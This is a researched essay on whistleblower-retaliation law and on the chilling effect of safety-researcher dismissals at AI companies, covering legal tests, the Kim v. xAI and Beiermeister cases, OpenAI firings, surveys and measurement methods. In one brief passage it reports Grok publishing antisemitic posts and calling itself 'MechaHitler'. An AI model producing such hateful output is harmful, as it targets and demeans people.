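The three-step test works poorly when an employer has more than one motive. Kruger explains that it dates from a time when the law generally presumed a single reason for each dismissal, either lawful or unlawful. If the manager really was unhappy with the engineer's work, she will struggle to prove that the review was a pretext, even if he would have kept her if she hadn't raised her safety concern. Courts still use the test for many discrimination and retaliation claims, and often for those under New York's section 740.

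### The contributing-factor test

California has a different rule for section 1102.5, its general whistleblower law. The employee must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the decision to punish her. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have made the same decision for legitimate reasons without the report. California juries are told that this means "highly probable", a higher standard than "more likely than not" but a lower one than "beyond a reasonable doubt".

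The legislature adopted these burdens in 2003, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, but some courts kept using the older test until Wallen Lawson's case. Lawson stocked PPG's paint in Lowe's stores. He said his supervisor, Clarence Moore, told him to tint slow-selling paint to shades nobody had ordered, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to the ethics hotline and told Moore he would not take part. PPG investigated and eventually told Moore to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. Some months later, Moore and his own supervisor recommended firing Lawson for poor performance, and PPG fired him.

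A federal judge applied the three steps and ruled for PPG without a trial, because Lawson had not shown that the company's reason was a pretext. The California Supreme Court held that he didn't need to, because an employee can meet the burden of proof even if the employer also had a genuine lawful reason. PPG warned that this would send too many meritless claims to trial. The court answered that employers can still defeat a claim early by showing they would have made the same decision anyway.

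The ruling corrected the test but didn't decide whether PPG had retaliated. PPG had a real argument, since Lawson often missed his sales targets and his scores had fallen. But Moore helped produce those scores, and he kept doing so after Lawson accused him of fraud. A safety researcher who reports her own manager could face the same problem, because the performance record used to justify her dismissal may itself be retaliation.

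The engineer's poor review isn't open to that suspicion because it came before her report, but the company had gone a year without firing her over it. If the dates and other evidence persuade a jury that the report played some part in her firing, the company must show that it would have fired her anyway. A single old review is weak evidence of that. An email sent before her report that proposed firing her would be much stronger.

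A hypothetical example shows why the second burden matters. Suppose a company scores its engineers out of 100 and fires everyone below 60. A manager gives an engineer 50, having taken off some points because she filed a safety report. If he took off five, she would have scored 55 and lost her job anyway, so the company should win. If he took off 15, she would have scored 65 and kept it. Managers don't record such deductions, so it is hard to know which happened. That uncertainty mostly hurts the employee under the three-step test and the employer under the California rule.

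The same burdens of proof apply to claims under SB 53, California's frontier AI law. S. 1792, the pending federal bill, would adopt nearly identical burdens from aviation law.

### Murray v. UBS

Sarbanes-Oxley, the securities law, uses the same burdens of proof as the aviation law. It would help the engineer only if the skipped test meant that the company had misled its investors. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024; Court's summary reproduced by Justia). Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for UBS and had to certify that it was independent. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to skew it. The supervisor, who had recently given him a strong review, told him to write what the business wanted and later recommended removing him. UBS fired Murray, and a jury found in his favor.

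An appeals court threw out the verdict because the jury had not considered whether UBS acted with "retaliatory intent", meaning something like hostility. In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a whistleblower has to show that the employer treated him worse because of his report, but does not have to show hostility. At an AI company, a manager might like and respect a safety researcher and still remove her because her reports keep delaying launches.

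Kruger writes that the California rule does require "retaliatory intent". The two courts may disagree less than they appear to, because the federal justices used the phrase to mean animosity.

In February 2025 the Second Circuit appeals court again threw out Murray's verdict against UBS. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the appeals judges thought this let jurors find UBS liable without proof that the report helped cause the firing. Murray lost an award of $903,300 and another $1.77 million for legal bills. In his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), he told the Supreme Court that, by his count, eight other federal appeals courts use the broader definition. The justices declined to hear him on 24 November 2025, more than 11 years after he sued (SCOTUSblog,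 *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*).

The two definitions could produce different results for the engineer. Suppose her manager was annoyed about the report and sat on the panel that chose whom to dismiss, but nobody remembers him mentioning it. A jury could find that his annoyance tended to affect the panel's choice, which would satisfy the broader definition. In New York, which is in the Second Circuit, a jury hearing a Sarbanes-Oxley claim would have to find that it actually affected the choice. California's high court quoted the broader definition in Lawson's case, so she could probably rely on it there.

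### California's 90-day presumption

Since January 2024, California's SB 497 has given employees a presumption in their favour if their employer acts against them within 90 days of certain protected activity. Lawyers disagree about which activity counts. National Law Review's *New California Law Makes It Easier for Employees to Establish Retaliation Claims* (2023) lists three sections of the Labor Code: 98.6, which protects workers who use their rights under the code, 1197.5 on equal pay, and 1102.5 on whistleblowing. JD Supra lists only the first two. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2023), which analyses the bill as introduced, also lists only those two, and for whistleblower cases it describes only a change to penalties. Senator Lola Smallwood-Cuevas, who wrote the bill, mainly wanted to protect people who report wage theft and unequal pay, according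 to a press release from her office.

California's presumption of retaliation does not appear in Labor Code section 1102.5, the whistleblower statute, but whistleblowers may still be able to use it. Section 98.6, which contains the presumption, protects conduct described in the chapter that begins at section 1101, and that chapter includes section 1102.5. An employee who reports lawbreaking can therefore argue that she also has a claim under section 98.6, where the presumption applies. It is less clear whether she could use the presumption in a claim under section 1102.5 alone.

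SB 53's protections are in a separate chapter that section 98.6 doesn't mention, so a researcher who warns of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law would probably not get the presumption of retaliation, even if her company fired her the next day.

The engineer has a good argument for the presumption, because the broken promise she reported was also a breach of state law and 60 days is within the limit. How much the presumption would help her depends on how a court reads the word "rebuttable". Some presumptions in California disappear once the other side produces contrary evidence, and the poor review might be enough for that. Others last until the other side disproves them, in which case the company would have to persuade the court that her report was not the reason.

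A fixed period is simple to apply, but an employer can wait until it ends to retaliate. If the company fired the engineer on day 91, she would lose the presumption, though she could still use the timing as ordinary evidence. Another report would start a new period.

### Devin Kim and xAI

*Kim v. xAI* may become an early test of these rules at a frontier developer. Mint's *Former xAI engineer claims he was fired for raising safety concerns* reports that Devin Kim had worked on safety projects at Scale AI, a data company, including one that produced training data for systems that detect harmful content. In 2024 he was one of the first hires at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which develops the chatbot Grok. He joined the team that refines models after their initial training, and within months he was leading work on its research tools.

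Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the lawsuit. Kim says he repeatedly complained that xAI was neglecting safety, which "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, from promoting discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. In July 2025 Grok published antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised, blaming outdated code and users' extremist posts. Kim says he then worked on re-evaluating Grok's political bias and discriminatory tendencies.

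Most of Kim's accusations concern his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba. According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, the complaint says that Musk wanted proper safety testing and that Ba disregarded him. Ba allegedly told Kim that "AI will kill us all anyway" and indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed badly. Kim also alleges that Ba misrepresented a coding model, Grok Code 1, to avoid testing that European Union rules required, and that Musk had to intervene.

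Kim planned to present his safety findings and recommendations to the company's leaders in the week of 15 September 2025. He says that before he could, Ba called him into his office and told him they should "go [their] separate ways". Mint reports that he worked at xAI until October, while Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) dates the firing to September. Both could be true if he stayed on the payroll for a few weeks.

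He sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in Santa Clara County on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX planned to list its shares. The week before, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had announced that he would be its president. He claims retaliation and wrongful discharge, and seeks compensation, punitive damages and a declaration that the companies broke the law. He also says he forfeited equity, according to *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a law firm's summary.

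Neither company immediately responded to Reuters, and no court answer or ruling appears to be public. The company has since changed its name twice and is now SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, according to Hindustan Times' *SpaceX's AI subsidiary rejects liability in UK lawmaker’s lawsuit*. Ba left in February 2026 and is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto.

If Kim's account is accurate, he has fairly good evidence of cause. The man who fired him had heard the complaints himself, so his knowledge of them is not in dispute. The timing is suspicious, and "separate ways" is not a reason a company can later document. If his retaliation claim rests on section 1102.5, he only needs to show that the complaints contributed to the firing, and xAI would then have to prove that it would have let him go anyway. His wrongful discharge claim is harder to prove, because California courts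 require the unlawful reason to be a substantial reason for the firing.

The companies could reply that Kim had complained for months without being fired, and that xAI had promoted him. If safety complaints got people fired, he would perhaps have been fired sooner. The best answer to this is the planned presentation, which would have taken his complaints to people above Ba. The companies could also say that Kim and Ba disagreed about engineering priorities, or produce evidence about Kim's work that nobody outside has seen. Ba's alleged remarks suggest that he cared little about safety, but they don't show that Kim was fired for raising it.

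Kim may have more trouble showing that the law protected his reports. SB 53 was not yet in force when he lost his job. Section 1102.5 protects only reports of suspected lawbreaking, and a prediction that xAI would commit unlawful acts does not clearly qualify. The allegation about evading testing is far more specific, but it concerns European law, which Section 1102.5 doesn't mention. Kim's case would be stronger if he could show that he had warned about discrimination that Grok was already causing, or that misdescribing the coding model also broke an American law.

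### Ryan Beiermeister and OpenAI

Kim's employer has not publicly said why it fired him. OpenAI said it fired Ryan Beiermeister, the safety executive who opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI fired her in January 2026, within weeks of her objections, and that she had also raised concerns about child safety.

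The child-safety concerns could improve her legal position, because a warning that the product would generate sexual images of children might count as a report of lawbreaking. The published accounts don't give her exact words or mention a lawsuit.

Under the three-step test, she would have to prove that the discrimination finding was a pretext. A court would consider when the male employee complained, whether anyone had encouraged him to, and whether OpenAI had fired other executives over similar complaints. Her case would be much weaker if he complained before she objected to adult mode. It would also be weaker if OpenAI sincerely believed him, because firing someone over a mistaken finding of discrimination is not necessarily retaliation.

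OpenAI might show that the person who made the decision had no stake in adult mode, which would help but wouldn't necessarily be enough. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), an executive fired a technician based on accusations from supervisors who resented his service in the Army Reserve. The Supreme Court held that the hospital could be liable for the supervisors' motives even if the executive didn't share them. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could be responsible if someone who wanted adult mode had prompted the complaint to get her removed, though no public evidence suggests that anyone did.

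Sayidali and colleagues write that almost no one can prove her firing was retaliation. This is a fair description of what outsiders can know, but it may underestimate what a court could establish, since a court could order OpenAI to produce the complaint and the emails about it. OpenAI would also find it hard to clear itself publicly, because it would have to reveal a personnel investigation.

### What complaint statistics measure

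The Labor Department's records may not show how often employers retaliate. Richard Moberly, a law professor, studied more than 700 of the department's decisions from the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the initial stage and 6.5% of appeals. Those figures are about two decades old, but the department's more recent annual tables still show that it upholds few complaints under the whistleblower laws it enforces and many more end in settlements.

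A low rate doesn't mean the other complaints were false. Some are weak, because anyone can file one without a lawyer, and people who lose a job sometimes blame an old argument with the boss. But many well-founded complaints also fail or end without a decision. The employee may miss the deadline, work for a company the law doesn't cover, or lack the documents to prove her case. She may withdraw because she has found another job. Several of these laws also let her take a slow case to federal court, as Walter Tamosaitis did, and the department then never decides it. Moberly also concluded that officials had read the law too strictly and in some cases misapplied it.

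In a hypothetical set of 1,000 complaints, 300 describe real retaliation. Of these, 60 fail because the employee missed a deadline or the law doesn't cover the employer, 120 settle, and 50 end when the employee withdraws or goes to court. Perhaps 30 of the remaining 70 employees can prove what happened. The department would then uphold 3% of all complaints, although employers had retaliated in 30%. The published rate would be the same if only 30 complaints had been genuine and all of them had succeeded. The rate alone doesn't show which situation is real, and it leaves out everyone who never complained.

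The figures are even less informative about AI companies. None of the laws the department enforces is specifically about AI safety, so an engineer who warned of a dangerous but lawful model would usually have no grounds to file a complaint with the department. Kim's claims rest on state law, so they won't appear in the tables either.

### Arbitration and confidential settlements

Many employees agree when they are hired to take any dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. A lawsuit normally makes the complaint, the employer's answer, the evidence and a reasoned decision public, while arbitration usually keeps them private. The next employee with a similar complaint can't find out about the earlier one or how the company explained it, and has no judge's ruling to clarify the law. Arbitration can be faster and cheaper than a trial, and some employees prefer the privacy because a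 new employer may search for their names.

California requires arbitration companies to publish basic data on employment cases, including the employer's name and who won. An outsider could use the data to count a company's disputes, but not to learn whether any of them concerned safety.

Private cases sometimes become public by accident. In 2025, xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets, in a dispute that partly concerned a finance employee who had left xAI. In its reply, OpenAI (2025) wrote that he had refused to take part in unlawful activity at xAI and had recently filed an arbitration demand saying so. Without the lawsuit, the public might never have learned of the demand, although OpenAI, as xAI's opponent, had reason to present him favourably.

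SpaceX has also tried to keep retaliation claims out of court. In June 2022 eight of its engineers helped write an open letter that criticised Musk's sexual remarks on social media. SpaceX fired four of them the next day and the other four within weeks. They sued in 2024, and SpaceX asked the court to send the case to arbitration, which all eight had agreed to in their contracts. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks Win Right* reports that a federal appeals court refused by two to one on 10 November 2026. The majority relied on a 2022 law that lets people take disputes about sexual harassment or assault to court despite such an agreement. The dissenting judge thought that workers could now escape arbitration by saying "the magic words". SpaceX denies the allegations, according to UNN's *Harassment, sexist remarks and unlawful dismissal*, and more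 than four years after the firings no court has examined whether they are true.

That exception wouldn't help someone who reported an unsafe model. Sarbanes-Oxley forbids agreements that force claims under it into arbitration, and S. 1792 would do the same for AI workers. A claim under section 1102.5 has no such protection, and California can't easily add it, because federal law favours arbitration and overrides state rules against it. In 2023 a federal appeals court blocked the state's attempt to stop employers from requiring arbitration agreements. It isn't publicly known whether Kim signed one. If he did, xAI could ask the judge to send his case to private arbitration before anyone has to answer his allegations in open court.

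Settlements can keep the details of a dispute from the public even after a lawsuit begins. The employer typically pays without admitting anything, and the employee promises not to discuss the terms. California restricts secrecy about the underlying facts in settlements of harassment or discrimination lawsuits, but that rule doesn't cover retaliation for a safety report. A company may settle because it did wrong or, as AECOM said in the Hanford case, to avoid the cost of litigation. If the settlement is confidential, outsiders can't check which.

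Public retaliation cases are therefore an unrepresentative sample. They tend to involve people who wanted publicity, could afford a long fight, or had no agreement that kept them out of court. Cases in which the company behaved well can also be missing, because arbitration decisions rejecting baseless claims usually aren't published.

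## How punishment of one employee silences others

When an employee raises a concern and then loses her job, some colleagues who had no part in the dispute may keep their own concerns to themselves because they fear being punished too. This is called the chilling effect. The concerns they withhold may be about completely different problems. US nuclear regulators write to plant operators when they see signs of this effect.

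Punishing one employee of an AI company has a harmful chilling effect when it silences others about things they could properly raise. Suppose a company has cleared an engineer to show certain logs to an outside evaluator. If she stops answering the evaluator's questions about them because a colleague was fired, the company loses communication it had agreed to allow. An engineer who never discusses an unreleased design with friends at other companies is a different case. She may simply agree that it should stay secret, and even if only the fear of dismissal stops her, the confidentiality rule is working as intended.

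When rules are unclear, a cautious employee will avoid even things the rules may allow. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 wrote in an open letter that employees were "now unclear on where they stand", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

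People also use the term "chilling effect" more loosely. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* reported that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who were trying to publish research on the risks of human-level AI. He also said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what it considered fit to publish. Strictly, a researcher affected by chilling never submits the paper, which is different from the company censoring it by refusing to release it.

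### A simple model

Suppose that an employee speaks up if the good she expects to do outweighs the chance of punishment times its cost:

*B > p × C*

Here *B* is how much she values giving the warning, *p* is how likely she thinks punishment is, and *C* is how much she would lose if punished. Sussek, in a University of Chicago dissertation on whistleblowing, describes the same trade-off, in which the information stays hidden if the expected loss from disclosing it exceeds what the employee is willing or able to bear.

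A hypothetical engineer would lose $2 million in equity if her company fired her, about as much as Kokotajlo risked. She thinks there is a 5% chance of this if she reports a problem, so her expected loss is $100,000. Then the company fires a colleague who had complained about safety, and she raises her estimate to 15%. Her expected loss is now $300,000, though nobody has done anything to her.

Suppose a colleague's dismissal raises the amount an employee expects to lose by reporting a safety problem from $100,000 to $300,000. The dismissal silences her only if the most she would give up to get the problem fixed lies between those two figures. If her limit is $50,000, she would have kept quiet anyway, and if it is $500,000, she still speaks. If 100 people know about problems of this kind, and 40 have limits below that range, 35 within it and 25 above it, the number willing to speak drops from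 60 to 25. A company can therefore have very outspoken critics and a serious chilling effect, because the critics are the people with the strongest feelings, and the warnings it loses come from people who were only fairly worried.

The dismissal can have this effect even if it wasn't retaliation. Suppose the engineer thinks the risk to the next person who complains is 25% if the company fired her colleague for complaining, and still 5% if it didn't. If she considers the two explanations equally likely, she will estimate the risk at 15%. Convincing evidence that her colleague had done something seriously wrong would bring her estimate back down to 5%.

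It is hard for a company to show its staff that it did not retaliate. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* points out that a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons to deny it, so OpenAI's staff can't learn much from its denial. Sayidali and colleagues discuss the dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, the executive who opposed OpenAI's "adult mode". They write that the near impossibility of proving it was retaliation "is its own message to everyone still inside the company." Even an employer that has behaved well would struggle to prove it, but it could still publish clear rules, which would tell staff what to avoid without revealing what anyone did.

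The other two terms can also change. *B* depends on whether the report would achieve anything, so an employee who has watched managers ignore a colleague's warning has less reason to give her own. *C* includes more than equity. A foreign engineer on a common type of US work visa generally has 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, and a legal victory may not restore a career. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won both of his legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remained unemployed, according to AIWI. Others did better, and of the six named whistleblowers whose cases AIWI describes, three founded organisations and one kept his job.

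People don't do this calculation, and some report wrongdoing out of duty whatever the consequences for them. But the model predicts that more people will report if losing a job harms them less, and researchers can check this.

### Unemployment benefits and safety complaints

The best evidence for that prediction comes from ordinary workplaces. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. They found that after these increases, workers at each facility filed more complaints with the workplace-safety regulator.

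The higher benefits also led officials to find more violations and impose more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints were about real problems rather than trivial ones. The effect was concentrated in firms with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where Heese and Pérez-Cavazos considered retaliation more likely. This pattern supports their explanation, because a general rise in workers' readiness to complain would probably have affected well-run firms too.

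The finding implies that before the increase, some workers knew about violations and said nothing because they couldn't afford to be fired. It doesn't directly measure a chilling effect, because the benefits changed how much being fired would cost workers, whereas a colleague's dismissal changes how likely they think it is. Either change has the same effect in the model, but real people may react more strongly to seeing someone they know fired.

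The sums at stake are also much larger at an AI company. For years, California capped its unemployment benefit at $450 a week for up to 26 weeks, or $11,700 in all, less than 1% of the $2 million in the example. A higher benefit would make little difference to a researcher with that much equity. A safeguard would have to protect the equity to reduce her expected cost by as much as the benefits reduced an ordinary worker's.

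*When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide: Deterring Worker Complaints Worsens Workplace Safety* finds that silence can also make workplaces more dangerous. The workers in that case feared immigration enforcement rather than retaliation by their employer. Similarly, foreign staff at an AI company that never retaliated could still withhold warnings because they were worried about their visas.

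### Experiments

Experiments can isolate the effect of threatened retaliation because the researchers decide who faces it. Liyanarachchi and Newdick (2009), in *The Impact of Moral Reasoning and Retaliation on Whistle-Blowing*, described wrongdoing at work to accounting students in New Zealand and found that they were less willing to report it when the threatened retaliation was more severe. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower protection*, had people play a laboratory game in which employees could report a manager's misconduct. Protecting the employees led to more reports, though some were false.

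These experiments are good evidence that the threat changes what people do or say they would do, but weak evidence of how large the effect would be at a frontier developer. Students who imagine losing a job risk nothing, and participants in a laboratory have no long working relationship with the manager. Given the false reports, a company that made reporting completely free of risk would probably receive more baseless accusations as well as more real ones, so it would need investigators who could tell them apart.

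### What AI company staff say about their reporting channels

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies. *AI Companies*, the page for AIWI's campaign to make companies publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that a large share of the people interviewed did not know about or understand their company's internal reporting system. Some suspected that a report would be useless, or even a trap that would make their working lives harder. At least one former insider said managers automatically found out when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing.

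One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. Another expected that using the official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination." If many people think this way, a company could truthfully say that it has never fired anyone for raising a concern while its staff stay silent for fear of a worse project or a slower promotion.

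AIWI doesn't give the number of people it interviewed or the percentage who held each view, so it's unclear how many people "a large share" refers to. People who are unhappy with their employer are also more likely to talk to an organisation that supports whistleblowers. The interviews show that some insiders distrust the channels and why, but they can't show how common this distrust is or whether one company is worse than another.

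AIWI has since designed a larger survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The core part takes five minutes and covers topics such as barriers to speaking up and the channels people would use. The survey doesn't collect IP addresses, and every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI screens out impostors with questions that only someone working at such a company could answer. It has promised a report, but no results appear to be public.

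The privacy measures will probably get more honest answers, but they make the results harder to interpret. If respondents don't name their employer, nobody can compare OpenAI with Anthropic, though AIWI says it doesn't intend to. Fear could look rarer than it is if the most frightened employees don't answer, or more common if angry employees are especially eager to respond, and there is no obvious way to tell which error is larger.

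*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study that attributes this silence to fear of reputational damage, which is different from fear of being fired. Stronger legal protections would do little to persuade an engineer to speak up if she is worried about looking naive in front of colleagues.

### Surveys of other workers

Surveys of the wider workforce have larger samples, but their figures seem to contradict each other. TWinFM's *Three-Quarters Of People Feel ‘Psychologically Safe’ At Work* (2026) reports on a study that Forrester Consulting carried out for SafetyCulture, a workplace-software company. In that study, 77% of frontline staff in the UK said they felt safe speaking up about problems or possible improvements, but only 63% of senior managers thought their workers felt this way. The newsletter HR Insights Today reports on a survey of more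 than 2,000 employees in which 71% of those who felt unsafe at work cited fear of backlash.

Both figures could be true of the same workplace. If 77% of employees feel safe, at most 23% don't, and 71% of that group is about 16% of the workforce. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the 16% is only an illustration, but it shows how a small, frightened minority can produce an alarming headline. That minority can still matter if it includes the few people who know about a serious problem. The British question also covered both suggesting an improvement and accusing a manager of hiding a failed test, which is much riskier.

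The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, asked people who had reported misconduct whether they had experienced retaliation. For 2020, 79% of those in the United States said they had, up from 44% in 2017. Retaliation included being shunned or getting a poor review, and respondents judged for themselves whether it was connected to their report. The figure excludes people who stayed silent, so it can't measure how much retaliation discourages reporting, though colleagues who hear about it will probably see reporting as riskier.

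HRreview's *Workers ‘staying silent’ over harmful AI errors for fear of retaliation* covers a survey of people who use AI tools in their jobs. The researchers warned that pressure to embrace AI could discourage staff from speaking up if they feared appearing to resist innovation. This effect may well be stronger at a company that sells AI, but the survey did not cover people who build it.

### Testimony from OpenAI after October 2026

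The three researchers OpenAI fired say their dismissals frightened former colleagues. Tomek Korbak said, in an account reprinted by the Hindustan Times, that people still at the company were telling the three they no longer dared to speak to outside organisations or report safety problems. Jasmine Wang wrote on X that the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why", KJZZ reported. She also worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on", according to The Hans India.

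OpenAI's research leaders denied that anyone had reason to be afraid. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), they wrote that the company had critical debates about safety every day and would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

Korbak is repeating what unnamed colleagues told him, and as a party to the dispute he has an interest in showing that the dismissals did harm. The colleagues who contacted him were probably friends who already sympathised with him. Wang was predicting how staff would react. But this is roughly the evidence one would expect if the fear were real, since a frightened employee is more likely to confide in a former colleague than to give an interview. The evidence makes it likely that some people at OpenAI became more cautious, but it doesn't show how many.

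There seems to be no first-hand public account from a current OpenAI employee. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, noted that people at the company had not commented at all, while former employees had. One former employee, Pamela Mishkin, warned staff at every AI company that they could be fired at any moment. The silence of current staff is consistent with a chilling effect, but also with ordinary good manners or legal advice not to discuss a colleague's dismissal. Any chilling effect is hard to observe from outside because people who are afraid to speak look the same as people who have nothing to say.

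Fear could particularly damage OpenAI's work with outside assessors, because frightened staff may censor themselves. However, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* cites research suggesting that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they had not shared with senior management. How openly they speak presumably depends on whether they trust the arrangement.

OpenAI's November 2026 terms with one assessor, Apollo Research, may also discourage employees. thezvi reports that Apollo can't publish information from its discussions with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so. These terms protect OpenAI from published rumours, but an employee who has no documents might reasonably conclude that talking to Apollo would achieve little. In the model, that would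 reduce *B*, while the dismissals have raised *p*.

### Google DeepMind and the turn to anonymity

Current employees of Google DeepMind have described their fears anonymously. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that staff at DeepMind's London laboratory objected to a broad non-disparagement clause, which many had signed as a condition of being hired. Wilkins (2026) described growing frustration there in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. According to the Bulgarian article *Google сплашва служителите си, за да не говорят за опасностите*, one employee said the clause's purpose was basically to intimidate people, even if it was unenforceable.

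This is better evidence than Korbak's in one respect, because these employees were talking about themselves. It also suggests that a company can frighten staff without punishing anyone, since the article describes no case in which Google used the clause and mentions doubts about whether it ever would. But the same employees said that dozens of colleagues had joined a discussion group about the clause, where some openly criticised the clause and referred to Orwell's *1984*. Staff were apparently willing to complain to each other, and the clause mainly deterred them from speaking publicly under their own names.

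AIWI's case collection shows a similar preference for anonymity. The six named cases span several years, while the 16 anonymous disclosures to journalists all date from a single year. AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting now far outpaces public disclosure. Fear is one plausible reason, but by then more reporters were also covering AI and the companies had more employees, so anonymous stories might have increased even if employees were no more afraid. AIWI also selected the cases from a longer list, so the ratio is a weak measure of how common each kind of disclosure is.

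If employees go to journalists instead of falling silent, the company may lose more than the public does. It learns about the problem from a newspaper and can't ask the source for details. It may then respond with a leak investigation, which frightens more people. In one of AIWI's anonymous cases, OpenAI's security team allegedly built a special version of ChatGPT with access to staff emails, documents and Slack messages, and used it to work out who could have seen leaked information. Employees who believe this will think they are less likely to stay anonymous than they did before.

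### The Pacing the Frontier letter

The strongest evidence against a general climate of fear is an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to pace AI development. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed it in July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. Wang later counted 1,386 signatories, including herself, and guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier developers, according to thezvi.

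Two years earlier, only five current employees had signed the Right to Warn letter, four of them anonymously. A rise from five to more than a thousand is hard to reconcile with the idea that people at these companies were generally too scared to express a view on safety.

Individual employees also spoke out. While he still worked at OpenAI, Mikita Balesni wrote publicly that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" to be allowed to say so. At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly supported parts of Jacob Coxon's warning in September and kept their jobs.

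But signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is much safer than reporting a problem alone. If companies had fired ten of the 1,386 signatories, the average risk to each would have been about 0.7%, and the expected cost to someone with $2 million at stake would have been about $14,000. An engineer who reports that her own manager skipped a test has no such group to share the risk with. The letter also made a general request to the government rather than accusing a particular company of breaking a rule. By mid-September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the idea of pacing.

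The letter also predates the October dismissals, so it can't show how people felt after them. One of the three people OpenAI fired had signed it, and all three had expressed alarm in public. Nothing published shows that they were fired for this, and more than a thousand other signatories are not known to have suffered for signing. But a nervous colleague at OpenAI would probably compare herself with the three safety researchers she knew rather than with strangers at other companies.

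Many of the roughly 90% who did not sign probably disagreed with the letter, never saw it or don't sign petitions, so the missing signatures aren't evidence of fear either. The letter shows that in July 2026 a large minority would openly take a position on AI policy, but not whether the same people would have reported a specific failure by their employer.

### How to measure the effect at an AI company

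The most direct way to measure this effect would be to ask the same employees the same questions before and after a visible dismissal, and to ask staff at another company too. Suppose the share of OpenAI safety staff who would tell an evaluator about a serious problem fell from 80% in September to 55% in December, while at Anthropic it fell from 80% to 75%. The five-point drop at Anthropic might reflect a change in the general mood, leaving 20 points as an estimate of the dismissals' effect. The true effect could be larger, because people at Anthropic read about the dismissals too. An outside organisation would have to run the survey and promise not to report results for very small teams, or frightened employees would not answer. No baseline survey from before October appears to be public.

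AI companies could also compare the number of reports reaching their internal channels in the weeks before and after a dismissal. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) makes a similar comparison for OSHA, examining how the number of tips changed after the agency publicised enforcement actions. A fall in reports could mean that people were afraid or that there was less to report. A rise in the anonymous share would be easier to interpret, because it suggests that people still had concerns but no longer wanted to put their names to them.

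Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos noted in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* that there was no large-sample evidence on what happens to people who report, and set out to trace the careers of up to 1,168 people who had sued companies for defrauding the US government. An AI company could use its own records to compare the pay, promotions and departures of employees who raised a concern with those of similar colleagues who did not. If the two groups did equally well, publishing the result might reassure people far more than another promise not to retaliate. When AIWI rated six AI companies, none published information about the outcomes of reports.

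The most useful figure for safety would come from investigating incidents. After each serious one, investigators could ask who had noticed the problem beforehand, whether they had told anyone, and if not, why. Before the Hugging Face attack, for example, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about weak monitoring. If a company found that employees had known about the problems behind eight of its last ten incidents but had reported only two, it would know that it was missing warnings. It could then use the employees' reasons to count how many problems went unreported because of fear.

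## Company policies, outside channels and regulators as safeguards

An employee who is afraid to report a problem needs someone she can safely tell. Her company may have a reporting policy, and outside evaluators, lawyers and regulators may also listen, but these channels differ greatly in whether they can protect her from retaliation.

### Speak-up policies

A speak-up policy tells staff how to report a problem internally and forbids managers to punish them for it. It can get a warning within a day to the people able to fix the problem. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied hotline records from about 1,000 US companies in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). Companies whose staff used the hotline more faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. This suggests that executives shouldn't treat a high number of reports as a bad sign. It doesn't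 prove that hotlines prevent misconduct, because well-run companies might both attract more reports and break fewer laws.

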